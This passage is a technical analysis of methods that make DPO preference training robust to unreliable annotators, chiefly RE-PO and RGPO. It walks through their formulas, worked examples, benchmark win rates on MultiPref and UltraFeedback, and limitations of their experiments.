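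None of the four gives each annotator a separate β. A developer who has estimated the annotators' precisions γ_k, from checks or from a reward model, could do this by rescaling them to average 1, choosing λ as usual, and setting β_k = λγ_k in the ordinary loss.

### Weighing each label by its chance of being right

*RE-PO* keeps a single β and gives each annotator a correct-label rate q_k instead. It applies the flip model to DPO, with the policy in place of the reward. Let p = σ(βΔ) be the probability that the current policy assigns to the label an annotator gave. The probability of observing that label is

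q_k p + (1 − q_k)(1 − p).

The method fits this with expectation-maximization. It first computes the probability that the label is correct,

w = q_k p / (q_k p + (1 − q_k)(1 − p)),

and then trains the policy on the loss

−w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p).

The new q_k is the average of w over all of annotator k's labels. To avoid passing through the whole data set after every step, the practical version moves q_k a tenth of the way toward the average over annotator k's labels in the current batch. Every q_k starts at 0.9.

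Suppose the policy gives a label a probability of 0.3. If the annotator's rate is 0.9, the weight is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. If the rate is 0.6, the weight is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. The derivative of the loss with respect to βΔ is p − w, so training moves the policy toward the chosen response with a strength of 0.49 at the higher rate and 0.09 at the lower. In ordinary DPO, the strength would be 0.70 for both.

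When an annotator is right more often than wrong (q_k above ½), w is larger than p, and the label still pushes the policy toward the response the annotator preferred, if only slightly. At q_k = ½ the push is zero, and below ½ it reverses. The paper describes a weight near zero as reversing the direction of training, so that the policy learns the opposite of a bad label, but the formula does this only when q_k is below ½.

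In one example, a prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single number. Both responses give the right number and then add an explanation, but the one labeled as better also invents and answers further questions. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.04. But the weight measures only whether the label agrees with the policy and the annotator's record, so it would be equally low for a correct label that contradicted a bias in the policy.

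### Comparison with simpler corrections

Two simpler corrections use one error rate ε for all labels. *Label smoothing* trains on −(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p), treating each label as wrong with probability ε. At the start of training, when p is ½, RE-PO's weight equals q_k and its loss matches label smoothing with ε = 1 − q_k. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed the other correction, rDPO, in 2024. It adjusts the loss so that on average it equals the loss on noise-free labels, but it requires knowing the true error rate in advance.

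These methods have different target policies. Suppose noise-free labels would favor a response 95% of the time, but annotators flip 10% of their labels. The response then gets 86% of the recorded choices.

| Method | Choice probability it aims for | Target Δ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86% | 18.2 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 79% | 13.1 |
| rDPO with the true error rate, or RE-PO with the true q | 95% | 29.4 |

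Label smoothing moves the policy further from the noise-free preference because it adds more noise to labels that are already noisy. It can still help by keeping the policy from becoming too confident about pairs with a single label.

The main experiments in *RE-PO* used two data sets built from the prompts of UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
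|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The researchers also added RE-PO to three other training losses. It raised the length-controlled win rate in all six of those comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, although label smoothing did better in two of them. RE-PO increased training time by about 11% on average.

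The 7-point gain on Mistral depends on the settings. With starting rates of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 in place of 0.9, the win rate was about 31%, and with other update speeds it ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%. These results are still above DPO's 28.5%, but only by 1.6 to 4.9 points.

### Does it help to tell annotators apart?

The data behind that 7-point gain contain no annotator identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The gain must therefore come from discounting labels that are unlikely under the policy, or from the softer loss that results, rather than from distinguishing careful annotators from careless ones.

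On MultiPref, RE-PO estimates a separate rate for each of the 227 annotators. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. With a different AI judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points. These runs differ from ordinary DPO both in estimating rates at all and in estimating them separately for each annotator. The paper and its appendices report no MultiPref run with one shared rate, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on knowing who gave each label.

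In theory, separate rates for each annotator should have limited benefit. Under random assignment, one average rate is enough to describe a pool of annotators who sometimes flip their labels, and separate rates only reduce the number of labels needed. They are also hard to estimate in MultiPref, which averages at most about 184 labels per annotator. With 184 labels on pairs with a reward gap of 1, the standard error for a rate near 0.9 is about 0.07, even if the policy's reward gaps are already correct.

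The theorem in *RE-PO* holds the policy fixed and assumes that its probabilities equal the true noise-free choice probabilities and are not all ½. With unlimited labels, repeating the reliability update then converges to annotator k's true reliability q_k from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof shows that the likelihood, as a function of q_k alone, has a single peak at the true value.

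In practice, the policy learns from the same noisy labels used to estimate each annotator's reliability, q_k, which can make the estimate wrong. If the policy has fitted the recorded choice frequencies exactly, including the errors, then q_k = 1 explains the labels best, and every annotator appears perfectly reliable. On MultiPref, most of the fitted rates were close to 1, with a tail of lower ones, and a higher starting value moved most of them even closer to 1. Many of these annotators may be reliable, but the dependence on the starting value suggests that the labels alone did not determine their rates.

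In a controlled test, the method's estimates closely followed the true rates. The researchers took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, added known amounts of random flipping and trained a small model. In the version with two annotators, both had labeled every pair. The errors also followed the flip model exactly, which human errors may not. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, proposes a version of DPO in which the chance of a flip depends on the pair.

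### Merging several labels before training

If each pair has several labels, the developer can estimate reliability before training, so that the policy's own errors cannot affect the estimates. Huang and colleagues take this approach in *reliability-guided preference optimization* (RGPO), which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They apply Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers: one response is better, the other is better, or they are tied. Each annotator gets a table of nine probabilities, and the average of the three entries for correct answers is that person's reliability score. They then label each pair with its most probable true answer and remove the pairs labeled as ties.

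The next step gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Let P be the share of the votes for one response, leaving out ties and counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's score. The agreement s is 1 minus the entropy of P in bits, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

½(1 + tanh s),

and β stays the same for every pair.

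This weight ranges only from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so no pair counts more than 1.8 times as much as another. The annotators' individual reliability changes it very little. If two annotators with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 outvote one with a score of 0.5, the weight is 0.58, compared with 0.54 if all three had equal scores. The method also replaces each pair's votes with a single winner, so training no longer uses the choice frequencies that indicate the size of the gap between the two responses.

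On MultiPref, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate was 35.6% with DPO and 38.3% with RGPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues got the largest gain by combining RGPO with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. This took the Qwen model from 73.1% to 80.1%.

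Removing one part of the method at a time showed that most of its gain on Llama 3 came from the choice of labels and pairs. The win rate was 37.5% with the estimated labels but no agreement weights, and 35.8%, barely above DPO, with the weights but ordinary vote counting. The method classified 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it trained on about 1,750 fewer pairs.

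Dropping contested pairs might help even without an estimate of each annotator's reliability. Huang and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence, and this gave only 36.1%. A closer test would remove the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly divided votes.

The reliability scores for MultiPref's annotators also differ greatly between the two methods: RGPO's averaged 0.65, while most of RE-PO's were close to 1. RGPO counts any departure from the estimated answer as an error, including a preference on a pair whose estimated answer is a tie. RE-PO attributes many of the same departures to close calls. Some of RGPO's lowest scores belonged to annotators who had labeled very few pairs, a problem that shrinking the scores toward the average would reduce.

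Huang and colleagues also applied RGPO to HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities. They used each label's position in the record instead, treating all labels listed first as one person's, all labels listed second as another's, and so on. The six positions received scores from 0.48 to 0.70, which the researchers interpret as real differences in labeling behavior. But not every pair has a label in the later positions. If those labels come mainly from contested pairs, their lower scores reflect harder pairs rather than worse annotators. With these substitute identities, RGPO improved Llama 3's length-controlled win rate by 3.0 points over DPO, slightly more than the 2.8 points it gained on MultiPref with real identities. To test whether identities matter, a developer could shuffle them among MultiPref's labels and train again. If the gain remained, it would have to come from something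 other than knowing which annotators are reliable.
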